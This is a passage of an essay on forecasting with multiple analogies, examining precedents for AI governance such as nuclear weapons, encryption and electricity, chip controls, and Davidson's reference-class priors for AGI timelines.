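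The benefit also disappeared easily. In another experiment, 97 students did an unrelated task after reading the stories and tried the puzzle 30 minutes or a week later. Without a hint, they were hardly more likely to solve it than if they had never read the stories, whether or not they had compared the stories. Catrambone and Holyoak did improve results after a week by using three stories, asking detailed questions about what the stories had in common, and rewording the puzzle slightly. An official who read two case studies on a training course last year probably won't think of what they have in common when making a decision.

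### When two cases share a mistake

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the two stories to share the right solution, but real precedents may not share one. Comparing them brings out whatever they have in common, including a mistaken idea about causes, and their agreement can make that idea look better supported than it is.

Spiro and colleagues found that students' beliefs about heart failure reinforced one another. A single muscle fibre in a laboratory loses force when stretched too far, an overstretched balloon goes slack, and the students assumed that all muscles work alike, so together these ideas seemed to confirm that stretching makes a heart fail. But the laboratory fibre came from skeletal muscle, which responds to stretching differently from heart muscle.

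Current is the same at every point in a simple series circuit, but beginners often believe that it weakens as it goes round. On one task in the circuit experiments, none of the people taught the pump analogy or the mouse analogy got this right. If the two groups had compared answers, they would have found that both analogies led to the same wrong conclusion, and they might well have become surer of it.

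Agreement between two precedents justifies less confidence if they tend to be wrong in the same cases. Suppose each gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time (49/58). If they share a flaw and are always wrong together, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, and a forecaster who says 84% is overconfident by 14 percentage points.

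A rival precedent can improve a forecaster's calibration before anyone knows which precedent is wrong. If two equally reliable precedents with independent errors support opposite answers, each answer has a 50% chance of being right. A forecaster who was 70% sure after the first precedent should therefore go down to 50% until there is a reason to prefer one of them.

None of these studies measured how confident people became after finding two cases that agreed. The nearest evidence is a 1996 experiment by Lassaline, which Holyoak describes. Students read about two invented animals and judged whether a property of one would also occur in the other. They thought it more likely when the animals had more features in common, and when they read that one feature caused another. If a mistaken causal story makes a conclusion seem more likely, a second case with the same story could plausibly strengthen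 the effect.

People may also tend to pick a second case with the same flaw as the first, because they remember cases that look alike. Holyoak describes a 1987 study by Keane in which people tried the tumour puzzle one to three days after reading a story with the same solution. Of those who had read about a surgeon treating a brain tumour, 88% thought of the story, compared with only 12% of those who had read about the general. Once reminded, both groups used the story equally well. Someone who wants a second precedent for an oil port will probably think of another oil port, and may have to search deliberately for anything else.

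### Putting rival explanations in a matrix

If seeing the alternatives side by side were enough, *analysis of competing hypotheses* should work well. An intelligence analyst lists the possible explanations along one side of a table and the evidence along the other. The analyst then takes each piece of evidence in turn, marks whether it is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who developed the method, calls it "surprisingly effective" and "proven" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

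Controlled tests do not support this claim. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use that method on a task with several possible explanations. Those who used it had recently been trained in it, while the others had no such training and were not told to use any particular method. The trained analysts were less likely to use relevant base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with.

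Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, report the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. Analysts who used the matrix gave probabilities that were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Coherent probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of explanations that exclude each other and cover every possibility should add up to 100%. A marginal difference in accuracy among 50 people doesn't show that the method does harm, but there is no sign of the improvement it is supposed to bring.

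A matrix can draw attention away from base rates. Suppose that nine in ten troop movements like the present one were exercises and one in ten came before an invasion. Analysts then intercept a message that is three times as likely before an invasion as before an exercise. The odds of an invasion rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, so an exercise is still more likely. But an analyst who marks the message as evidence against an exercise, and has no row for the base rate, would favour invasion.

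Other tests haven't been much more encouraging. In 2019 Whitesmith found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. Maegherman and colleagues tested it on legal decisions in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021). They expected people to favour evidence of guilt, but participants gave more weight to evidence of innocence whether or not they were assigned the method, so there was no bias of the expected kind to remove. Those assigned the method also apparently didn't apply it properly.

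These results count only partly against rival analogies. A hypothesis such as "they are preparing to invade" states what may be happening, while a good precedent also explains how it came about. That explanation helped the person who switched from water to crowds. But the tests show that analysts can have several possibilities to consider and still weigh them no better than before.

### Choosing a second analogy

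A useful second analogy leads to a different answer from the first on the question that matters, for a reason someone can check. Two cases can differ in many other ways and still lead to the same answer. For example, the 1918 pandemic was much more severe than the 1957 one, but both viruses spread, so neither case could cast doubt on the assumption in 1976 that swine flu would spread. Only a case in which a new virus had died out could have done that.

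The forecaster has to settle on the question before looking for a rival analogy. In an experiment that Holyoak describes, students read about countries on two imaginary planets. One country was poor but had a strong army. Students who had been thinking about economics matched it with a poor country on the other planet, and those who had been thinking about armies matched it with a strong one. A forecaster who looks for "another case like this one" without saying in what respect may likewise choose a case that fits whatever they were last thinking about.

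The next step is to ask what would look different in the case being forecast if the rival analogy were the better guide. A virus that was dying out would leave few cases outside the army camp, and investigators in 1976 had found none in people elsewhere. This favoured the rival but did not settle the matter, because a pandemic can also begin slowly. If nobody can think of evidence that would show which precedent fits better, the forecaster should keep both possibilities open and be less confident in each.

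No experiment in this research compared choosing a second analogy because it disagrees with the first to choosing one because it resembles the first. The case for choosing one that disagrees rests on the circuit and heart examples, where the correction came from an analogy that gave a different answer on the exact point of error, and on the fact that shared errors don't cancel when estimates are combined. The forecaster also has to understand the rival analogy and find it plausible, since people learn little from alternatives they can easily dismiss.

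## Which precedents are used for AI, and what do their likenesses and differences show?

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons for artificial intelligence, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and the new electricity. Many aren't precedents and so can't show what will happen. Comparing AI with a brain, for example, may describe it, but a brain has no outcome to use as a forecast. Fewer of the comparisons refer to something that has already happened. Of these, nuclear weapons are the dominant one in discussions of catastrophic risk or international security.

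### Nuclear weapons

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, was a precedent for regulating technology. Others have called for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Scholars have looked at the history more closely. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it, and sorted them by the problem they address:

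- How to govern a powerful technology in its early years. These works study the period after the discovery of fission in 1938, when the physicist Leo Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their results secret, and the plans for international control that followed the war.
- How rival states can live with the danger. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, so that a country holds back from seizing a decisive lead in AI because its rivals could attack its data centres.
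- Which international institutions and agreements might help. Many of these works consider an "IAEA for AI", and most of those also stress its limits.
- How to regulate safety at home, for example by making developers show that a system's risks are below a set limit, as nuclear regulators do.

Critics object that nuclear weapons are a single type of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also software, is hard to detect, and is developed by private companies. It changes fast and unpredictably, and experts disagree about its dangers.

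Hatz replies that a precedent can inform policy despite large differences. Analysts can use concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, to describe how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. That history also includes failures to avoid, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because governments once seriously considered handing their most powerful weapon to an international body.

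These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they are less useful for forecasting. Deterrence gives analysts a vocabulary, but whether the threat of attack would deter anyone depends on facts about data centres that nuclear history doesn't contain. Governments once discussed international control, which shows that such a plan is conceivable but not that it would succeed. The failures can support a forecast only if their causes recur. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American proposal for international control, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. This is a warning about AI if the leading country again proposes rules that would preserve its lead, so the two cases need to be alike only in the cause of the failure.

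The way Hatz selected works also made the review likely to find the analogy useful. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so writers who saw no lessons for AI in nuclear history were less likely to be among the 43.

The history of the Szilárd precedent is also open to dispute. The historian Mark Walker found in German records that the army's weapons office had learned how to make graphite pure enough for a reactor, and chose heavy water mainly for economic reasons. This contradicts the popular story that Szilárd's campaign for secrecy crippled the German programme by leading its scientists to reject graphite in favour of heavy water. Someone who cites Szilárd to show that secrecy works may therefore be wrong about what happened.

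### Electricity and other rivals

The other main precedents draw attention to different outcomes.

| Precedent | Who argues along these lines | What it suggests about AI | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Andrew Ng, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, all computer scientists | It will be useful almost everywhere but take decades to transform the economy | AI needs no new wires to every home, and can carry out tasks by itself |
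| The Industrial Revolution | People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" | Machines will replace mental work as they once replaced muscle | AI affects office and service work more, and may spread faster |
| Biotechnology | The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023 | Researchers can stop dangerous work until they agree on rules | AI researchers agree less about the risks |
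| The internet | Mozilla, in a joint statement on AI safety and openness | Developers who share their work can largely govern themselves | People worried about the dangers of AI from the start |
| The arrival of another species | The historian Yuval Noah Harari | It may have aims that people can't understand or control | People build AI and train it on human writing |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. They reject treating AI as a separate species, a habit they find in both hopeful and fearful visions of the future. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, suggests that they may still understate AI's impact.

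The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* forecasts slow change because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability has much economic effect. The paper acknowledges that many readers find this argument useful for thinking about the economy but not about safety. Their doubt about safety is reasonable, because a criminal who wants to misuse a model has much less to reorganise than a company, which can take years to reorganise its accounts department.

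Electricity and the Industrial Revolution also differ as precedents for AI's effect on workers. In factories, electricity mostly replaced other sources of power, and few people feared it would destroy jobs on a large scale. Early industrial machines replaced workers, and for about 50 years the machines' owners gained while wages stagnated or fell. Which precedent fits better depends on how much of a job AI can take over and how quickly people find other work.

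The biotechnology precedent includes both a success and a failure. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how scientists in the 1970s voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under restrictions. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, in breach of his country's regulations. Vermeer thinks the earlier pause worked because a small community agreed on a narrow, technical risk. AI developers had no such agreement in 2023, and they, including many who had signed the call for a pause, ignored it.

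*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* adds that biologists work within a system of mandatory disease reporting and laboratory standards. Someone who borrows a proposal from biology may forget that it depends on that system.

The arrival of an alien civilisation is a vivid comparison for AI but hardly a precedent, because nobody has seen it happen. Contact between human societies has known outcomes, but it differs from AI because neither society built the other.

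Rival precedents can also be more alike than they look. An article in City Journal on the boom in AI investment rejects railways and electricity as "category errors", since AI neither moves people nor produces energy, and proposes the chemical industry instead. The same objection applies to that choice, since AI doesn't produce chemicals either. On the article's own figures, the choice hardly matters. Peak spending on railways was nearly three times current AI spending as a share of the economy, and spending on electricity and chemicals was about three times the AI level. All three precedents suggest that the boom could grow a lot further. All three industries also transformed the economy, so none of them shows what happens to investment in a technology that disappoints.

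### Who can have the technology?

Nuclear weapons and electricity seem to support opposite conclusions about how far governments can control who has the technology. Limiting the comparison to this question makes Neustadt and May's lists of likenesses and differences much shorter, because most features of a bomb or a power station are irrelevant to it.

Governments have kept nuclear weapons to a small group of countries. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, dozens have had the means to make or acquire them, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Keeping knowledge secret worked less well, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Control therefore came to depend on things that inspectors can find, such as uranium, plutonium, missiles and test explosions.

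These are the likenesses between AI and nuclear weapons that bear on control:

- Both have military uses, so governments have a strong motive to restrict them.
- Building the most capable versions takes rare expertise and a lot of money.
- Both depend on physical inputs from a limited number of suppliers. For AI, the main one is advanced computer chips.
- Some experts think either could cause a global catastrophe, which gives even rivals a reason to cooperate.

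And these are the differences:

- A finished AI model is a file, which people can copy at almost no cost. Nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium.
- Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect.
- Governments owned nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI.
- The same chips and models have many harmless uses, so restricting them costs more.
- No event has alarmed the world about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb.

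Critics often add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, while AI has none. The historian Röhrlich replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states had to negotiate that line, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where it lay. This supposed difference therefore disappears. She also calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb, which reduces a second supposed difference between nuclear technology and AI.

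Electricity spread to almost everyone who could pay for it. Governments regulated how companies installed and sold it, often after accidents. In New York, deaths from overhead cables in the 1880s led the city to make companies bury their wires. In Britain, the government set up a board in 1926 to build a national grid, which made electricity cheaper and more widely available.

The likenesses between AI and electricity are these:

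- Both are useful in almost every industry, so a ban would be very costly.
- Private companies developed and sold both.
- Many customers buy them from large central suppliers instead of producing their own.

And these are the differences:

- A supplier can cut off a customer's electricity, but nobody can switch off a model that the customer has already downloaded.
- Many companies could build generators, while few can make the most advanced chips.
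- One household's electricity supply doesn't threaten another country, so governments had little reason to deny it to anyone.

The last difference greatly weakens electricity as a precedent. Governments never seriously tried to limit it to a few users, so its spread doesn't show that they would have failed. A useful precedent to set against nuclear weapons would be a technology that a government tried and failed to restrict.

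### A better rival

One precedent in Vermeer's study is encryption, which was almost entirely a government matter in the United States until the 1970s. When academics invented an encryption method suited to commercial use, the National Security Agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. For the next two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones. The restrictions probably slowed the spread of these products, but determined users got them anyway. Some evidence also suggests that American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. The government largely dropped the restrictions within a few years after the National Academies criticized them in a 1996 report.

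The first three rows of this table give Vermeer's ratings of his four technologies. The last summarises how control turned out.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
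| What happened to control | Ten countries built weapons | Government handed control to private bodies | Restrictions slowed its spread, then collapsed | Researchers mostly kept to the rules |

Nuclear technology and encryption differ in both their barriers and their physical assets, so comparing them can't show which matters more. Genetic engineering helps a little, because it has low barriers but involves cell cultures and patients, which regulators can monitor. Its rules mostly held, which suggests that physical assets matter more. But the researchers also agreed with the early rules, which may explain why they held, and four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

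### The facts that decide between them

The precedents conflict partly because "having" AI can mean being able to train a model or having a copy to run. AI resembles nuclear technology in that training a leading model requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which is why the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. But training produces a file of numbers, the model's *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. AI resembles encryption in that companies have published the weights of many capable models, and no government can recall the copies.

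Theft also matters more for AI. A spy who stole the design of a bomb still had to find plutonium or enriched uranium, while someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Small risks of theft add up quickly when one failure is enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies each hold a dangerous model and that each has a 5% chance per year of having it stolen, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep it safe for five years is 0.95^25, or about 28%. Hatz's review includes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime secrecy wouldn't keep rival AI teams far behind.

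Control over chips may not last either. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train, governments can monitor everyone able to spend $100 million, and the cost of training an equally capable model halves every year. The cost would fall below $100 million after about three years and four months, and the controls would no longer cover everyone who could build such a model. If the cost halved only every five years, the controls would last almost 17 years. The likeness between chips and uranium therefore depends on how fast training gets cheaper, which is on neither list. Making a nuclear bomb has become somewhat easier since 1945, but it is still slow and difficult for most countries.

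The timing of international agreement therefore matters. Röhrlich points out that states took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the IAEA, and that they adopted the safeguards they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. An agency that took as long to create would be useful if chip controls could last 17 years, but far too late if they could last only three.

Nuclear weapons are therefore the best of these precedents for predicting who can build the most capable models, as long as building them requires scarce chips. Encryption is a better guide once a model's weights are public or stolen. Electricity fits models that companies run on their own computers and sell access to, because a government can regulate the supplier and the supplier can cut off a customer. A forecaster who uses only one of these precedents is likely to be wrong about the other two situations.

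Vermeer also thinks the choice of precedent depends on what AI is like. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, he thinks governments can learn from nuclear controls. If it poses little risk, he suggests the internet as a precedent. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he warns against repeating the restrictions on encryption and prefers something like the rules for genetic engineering. A forecaster can check which of these conditions an AI model meets, but the answer can change as training gets cheaper.

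Narayanan and Kapoor call attempts to stop AI from spreading brittle, because they rely on a single chokepoint. They would rather build resilience, meaning defences distributed across society. The calculations above support their point about the chokepoint, but brittle controls can still be worth having if they give society three years to build those defences.

Neustadt and May would also ask which new facts should change a forecaster's mind. If small companies regularly matched the leading models within months using ordinary computers, the nuclear precedent would lose most of its value. It would become much more useful if the United States and China let inspectors count the chips in each other's data centres.

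### Should people stop using analogies for AI?

Some writers would drop most of these comparisons and argue directly from how AI systems work and how people train them. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a guide to using analogies, refers readers to Matthew Barnett on how analogies mislead people who treat them as the main support for a conclusion. These critics object that people choose comparisons to fit the view of AI they want to present. A chimpanzee that people have raised from birth may still attack them as an adult, so it suits someone who fears that AI will turn on its makers. Someone more hopeful could choose a golden retriever. Both animals illustrate what might happen without showing how likely it is.

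One reply to this objection is that nobody can avoid analogies altogether. A writer who says that AIs will be "born" into human society has compared them to children without admitting it. If the writer made the comparison openly, readers would know which likeness to check. Another reply is that people should use analogies in pairs, naming a plausible rival to their own and explaining where AI lies between the two. Both replies are fair, but they don't fully answer the objection, because two badly chosen analogies may be no better than one.

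Maas surveys comparisons for AI to show what each one leads policymakers to notice, without judging which is best. Calling AI a product, for example, suggests using product-safety law, which may overlook risks that arise during development. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different legal consequences. The effect of such framing can be modest, though. In a 2011 experiment Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, and people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures, but a majority in both groups still preferred law and order.

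He also argues that an analogy can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is true of an analogy used to describe something, but a precedent used to forecast implies an outcome that may not happen.

The question of control gives some support to both sides. Once people knew how fast training gets cheaper and who holds the weights, they could continue the argument without mentioning bombs or power stations, as the critics would wish. But nuclear history suggests looking for a physical chokepoint, and the history of encryption suggests asking whether copies can get around it, so someone who knew only one of these histories might have checked only one of the facts.

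## Does weighing several precedents correct overconfidence about AI?

Nuclear technology, encryption and electricity each fit a different part of the question of who can have AI, so someone who weighs all three ought to be less sure of the answer than someone who knows only one. It would take an experiment to find out whether this improves calibration. Researchers could ask some people to weigh several precedents before forecasting AI, let others use their own methods, and compare how well calibrated the two groups are.

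I found no test of whether weighing several precedents corrects overconfidence about AI, though one may exist. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, has a first-round list of forecasting techniques, including Delphi panels, role play, prediction markets and calibration training, but the list doesn't include structured analogies.

### The nearest evidence

The closest thing to a test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast long-term threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts on the threats, and others were *superforecasters*, people with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

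On AI, both groups expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress most. These results don't show what method any forecaster used. The three tests also measure the same wave of progress, so the low forecasts are closer to one error than to three. People can be overconfident that AI will change little as well as that it will change a lot. Someone who is 95% sure that little will change is making as bold a claim as someone who is 95% sure of an upheaval, and a list of slow-moving technologies would only make the first person more confident.

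AI experts and superforecasters hardly converged on AI risk after extensive debate, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, although both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by then. Part of the disagreement seems to be about speed, because sceptics tend to expect gradual change and put the chance of a catastrophe over 1,000 years at 30%.

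If humanity survives to 2100, that will hardly show which group was better calibrated, because the experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. Someone who started out thinking both groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%.

Good forecasting records on other subjects also don't settle whether weighing several precedents corrects overconfidence about AI. The evidence for using comparison classes comes from tournaments whose questions were mostly about world politics less than a year ahead. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The disputed probabilities of extinction are all below 10%.

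*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that nobody can yet score calibration on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, because it hasn't arrived and no forecast of its date has come true. Forecasters who are well calibrated on next year's test scores may not be well calibrated on a vaguer event decades away. No evidence shows how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting. In 2015, Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions about when AI would reach milestones like AGI and couldn't tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

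### A forecast from five precedents

Without a test, we can at least see how using several precedents changes a forecast. One question that can be checked later is whether an international body with the power to inspect AI developers will exist by the end of 2036.

Suppose an expert in structured analogies lists the five precedents below. The outcomes are real, but the similarity ratings are invented for illustration.

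| Precedent | What happened | Similarity (0–10) | International inspectors in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | States rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, then set up the IAEA in 1957 | 8 | Yes |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists agreed on restrictions, and countries made their own rules | 5 | No |
| Encryption | The United States restricted exports, then largely gave up | 4 | No |
| The internet | The American government handed control to private bodies | 3 | No |
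| Electricity | Governments regulated suppliers at home | 2 | No |

Green and Armstrong's rule is to forecast the outcome of the top-rated precedent, which here is yes. Weighting all five precedents by similarity instead gives yes a share of 8/22, or 36%. Removing the nuclear precedent changes the rule's forecast to no and reduces the weighted share for yes to zero.

Four cases are too few to justify a forecast of 0%, and one case is too few to justify 100%. *Laplace's rule of succession* avoids both extremes by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With one yes in five cases, it gives (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29%. The rule ignores the similarity ratings. The last column of this table shows the results if the expert decides that the IAEA arrived too late to count as a yes.

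| Precedents used | Share of ratings for yes | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule if the IAEA came too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear only | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| All five | 36% | 29% | 14% |
| All except nuclear | 0% | 17% | 17% |

Both ways of counting the IAEA are defensible. It opened twelve years after the Second World War, so a ten-year deadline set in 1945 would have passed without it. But it opened eleven years after the Baruch Plan, and eleven years after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 would be 2034, two years before the forecast's deadline. This choice halves the forecast from all five precedents, and the expert might make it without noticing.

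The four extra precedents would make someone who had been certain the answer was yes much less confident. That may well be an improvement, but it would be poorly justified. Governments had little reason to send international inspectors into power stations or software firms, so these cases provide almost no evidence about what happens when governments try.

Counting attempts instead of technologies leaves two cases, the Baruch Plan, which failed, and the IAEA, which succeeded. Laplace's rule then gives 50%, but the two attempts belong to the same history, and two cases are too few to support a precise figure. A more useful question is why one attempt failed and later ones did better. Hatz describes a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the later agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty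 became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like and why restraint would benefit them.

If they are right, a forecaster should watch for signs of that shared understanding, and studying a sixth or seventh technology would add little. Hatz also describes Zaidi and Dafoe's work on the years 1944 to 1951, when governments took seriously proposals for international control that would normally have seemed naive. A crisis over AI could bring a similar period, and a forecast based on ordinary years would then be too low.

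### Davidson's forecast of general AI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) made a much fuller attempt to forecast AI from several sets of past cases. Working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he asked how likely AGI was by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He started with Laplace's rule. Researchers had worked on AI since 1956 without producing AGI, and he counted this as 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. But it also implies that the founders of the field should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that they should also have expected a 91% chance within ten years.

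Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of serious work. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in his simplest model the chance after *n* years of failure is 1/(*N* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure for each year from 2021 to 2036 gives

chance of AGI by 2036 = 16/(*N* + 79).

Setting *N* = 2 gives Laplace's 20%. Davidson looked at four reference classes to find a better *N*. The table's forecasts for 1/130 and 1/170 come from putting his figures into the formula.

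| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | How informative he thought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to develop | More than 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | More than 0.5%; 4%; 12% | Most |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1/100, or on a stricter view 1/300 | Less than 9%, or 4% | Weakly |
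| Technologies that transformed work and society | Less than 1/130 | Less than 8% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least |

The first class contained 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. Davidson knew that a list of successes was biased and tried to allow for this in the cautious figure. The second class was a check on the method. If the same reasoning, applied to everything that scientists in 2020 hoped to build, predicted a huge number of world-changing inventions, the first-trial probability had to be too high. The conjectures had the best data but were the least like AGI.

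He combined the four classes by judgment rather than with a formula. He thought the first-trial probability was probably between 1/1000 and 1/100, and chose about 1/300, which gives 4%. He also thought other people could reasonably differ from his figures for each class by a factor of three or more.

Next, he changed what counts as an attempt. Instead of a year, it could be a 1% increase in the total work that researchers had done, which raised his central estimate to 8%. Or it could be a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system, which raised it to 15%. He gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three versions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. A simple weighted average is close to his final answer:

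0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 8%.

His full calculation also adjusted the weights to account for the failures so far and allowed for a later start to serious research. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

The reference classes alone gave 4%, and accounting for the fast growth in AI researchers and computing power doubled that figure. No list of past inventions contained this information about AI.

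Epoch AI calls the reference classes and the adjustments for researchers and computing power the most important part of the framework. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objects that a "first trial" at building AGI isn't a clear-cut event, so its probability is meaningless. The reply is that treating research as a series of attempts has little effect on the answer, which depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes used to set it. This defends the mathematics, but it also means that poorly chosen classes will produce a poor answer.

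### Where forecasts stand now

If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, Davidson's calendar-year model will count six more failures, and the chance of AGI in the remaining ten years of the forecast will be 10/379, or 2.6%. The model's forecast falls every year that AGI doesn't arrive, however much AI systems improve. His other two versions account for growth in research and computing power, but not for what the systems can do. Davidson presented his forecast as a starting point to update with other evidence, and a lot has appeared since.

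Forecasters who follow that evidence closely have moved the other way. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a company trying to build AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A colleague's forecast moved by a similar amount.

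The median date for an automated coder moved by about a year and a half within three months, which is a good reason for anyone in this field to keep their ranges wide. These dates don't directly contradict Davidson's 8%, since an automated coder isn't AGI, and they don't show that he was wrong, since neither event has happened yet.

### Reference class tennis

People who disagree about AI can both appeal to past cases. Hanson thinks forecasts of the distant future should start from a class of similar cases, and Yudkowsky was criticizing this advice when he complained about "reference class tennis". In the example in the LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*, one person forecasts the effects of the internet based on the invention of agriculture, and another based on television. Both are taking the outside view, and neither has a way to persuade the other.

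The charge is fair when each side has one favourite reference class and no record of how well it predicts. It is weaker against someone like Davidson, who used four classes, said how much he trusted each, and published a tool that lets readers enter their own figures. Readers who still disagree with him can see which input they dispute.

Kokotajlo made a related complaint in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He argues that the good evidence for the outside view concerns reference classes, but that people had begun to use the term for much else, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. One well-known forecasting model appears on both his list of things people call an outside view and his list of things they call an inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference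 class, and recommended that people drop both terms and name the method they are using.

One reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse words like "truth", and that the outside view is a helpful idea even when it means more than reference classes. The reviewer would rather ask people what they mean by it. Another reader still finds it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms, without assuming that one is better. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

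Either version of the advice helps with precedents. Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because it allows fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that description, the five precedents for an inspection body are five analogies. The studies that support "the outside view" used much larger and more uniform classes, so using that name for these precedents would overstate the evidence for relying on them.

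Yudkowsky himself argues about when past cases can be trusted at all. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato's opponent, Phaecrinon, distinguishes three situations. Past cases give the better forecast when people have done the same kind of task many times, can't calculate the details and are usually too optimistic, as with Christmas shopping or writing textbooks. A detailed model does better when people understand all the parts precisely, which is how engineers could land a spacecraft on the Moon without ever having done it before. Both approaches are weak when a process is new and nobody understands its parts well. People then argue over which resemblance matters, and nothing else may be similar enough to allow a forecast.

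Phaecrinon still prefers to argue about how the new process works, because people can test a claim about causes but not a claim that life is "like" sleep rather than "like" a candle. Plato replies that people should trust detailed reasoning only where it has a record of success, and that two people who agree on a mechanism may share a mistake. These are good replies, because confident stories about how AI will develop have a poor record too. But they show only that reasoning about mechanisms is unreliable, not that a distant resemblance is any more reliable.

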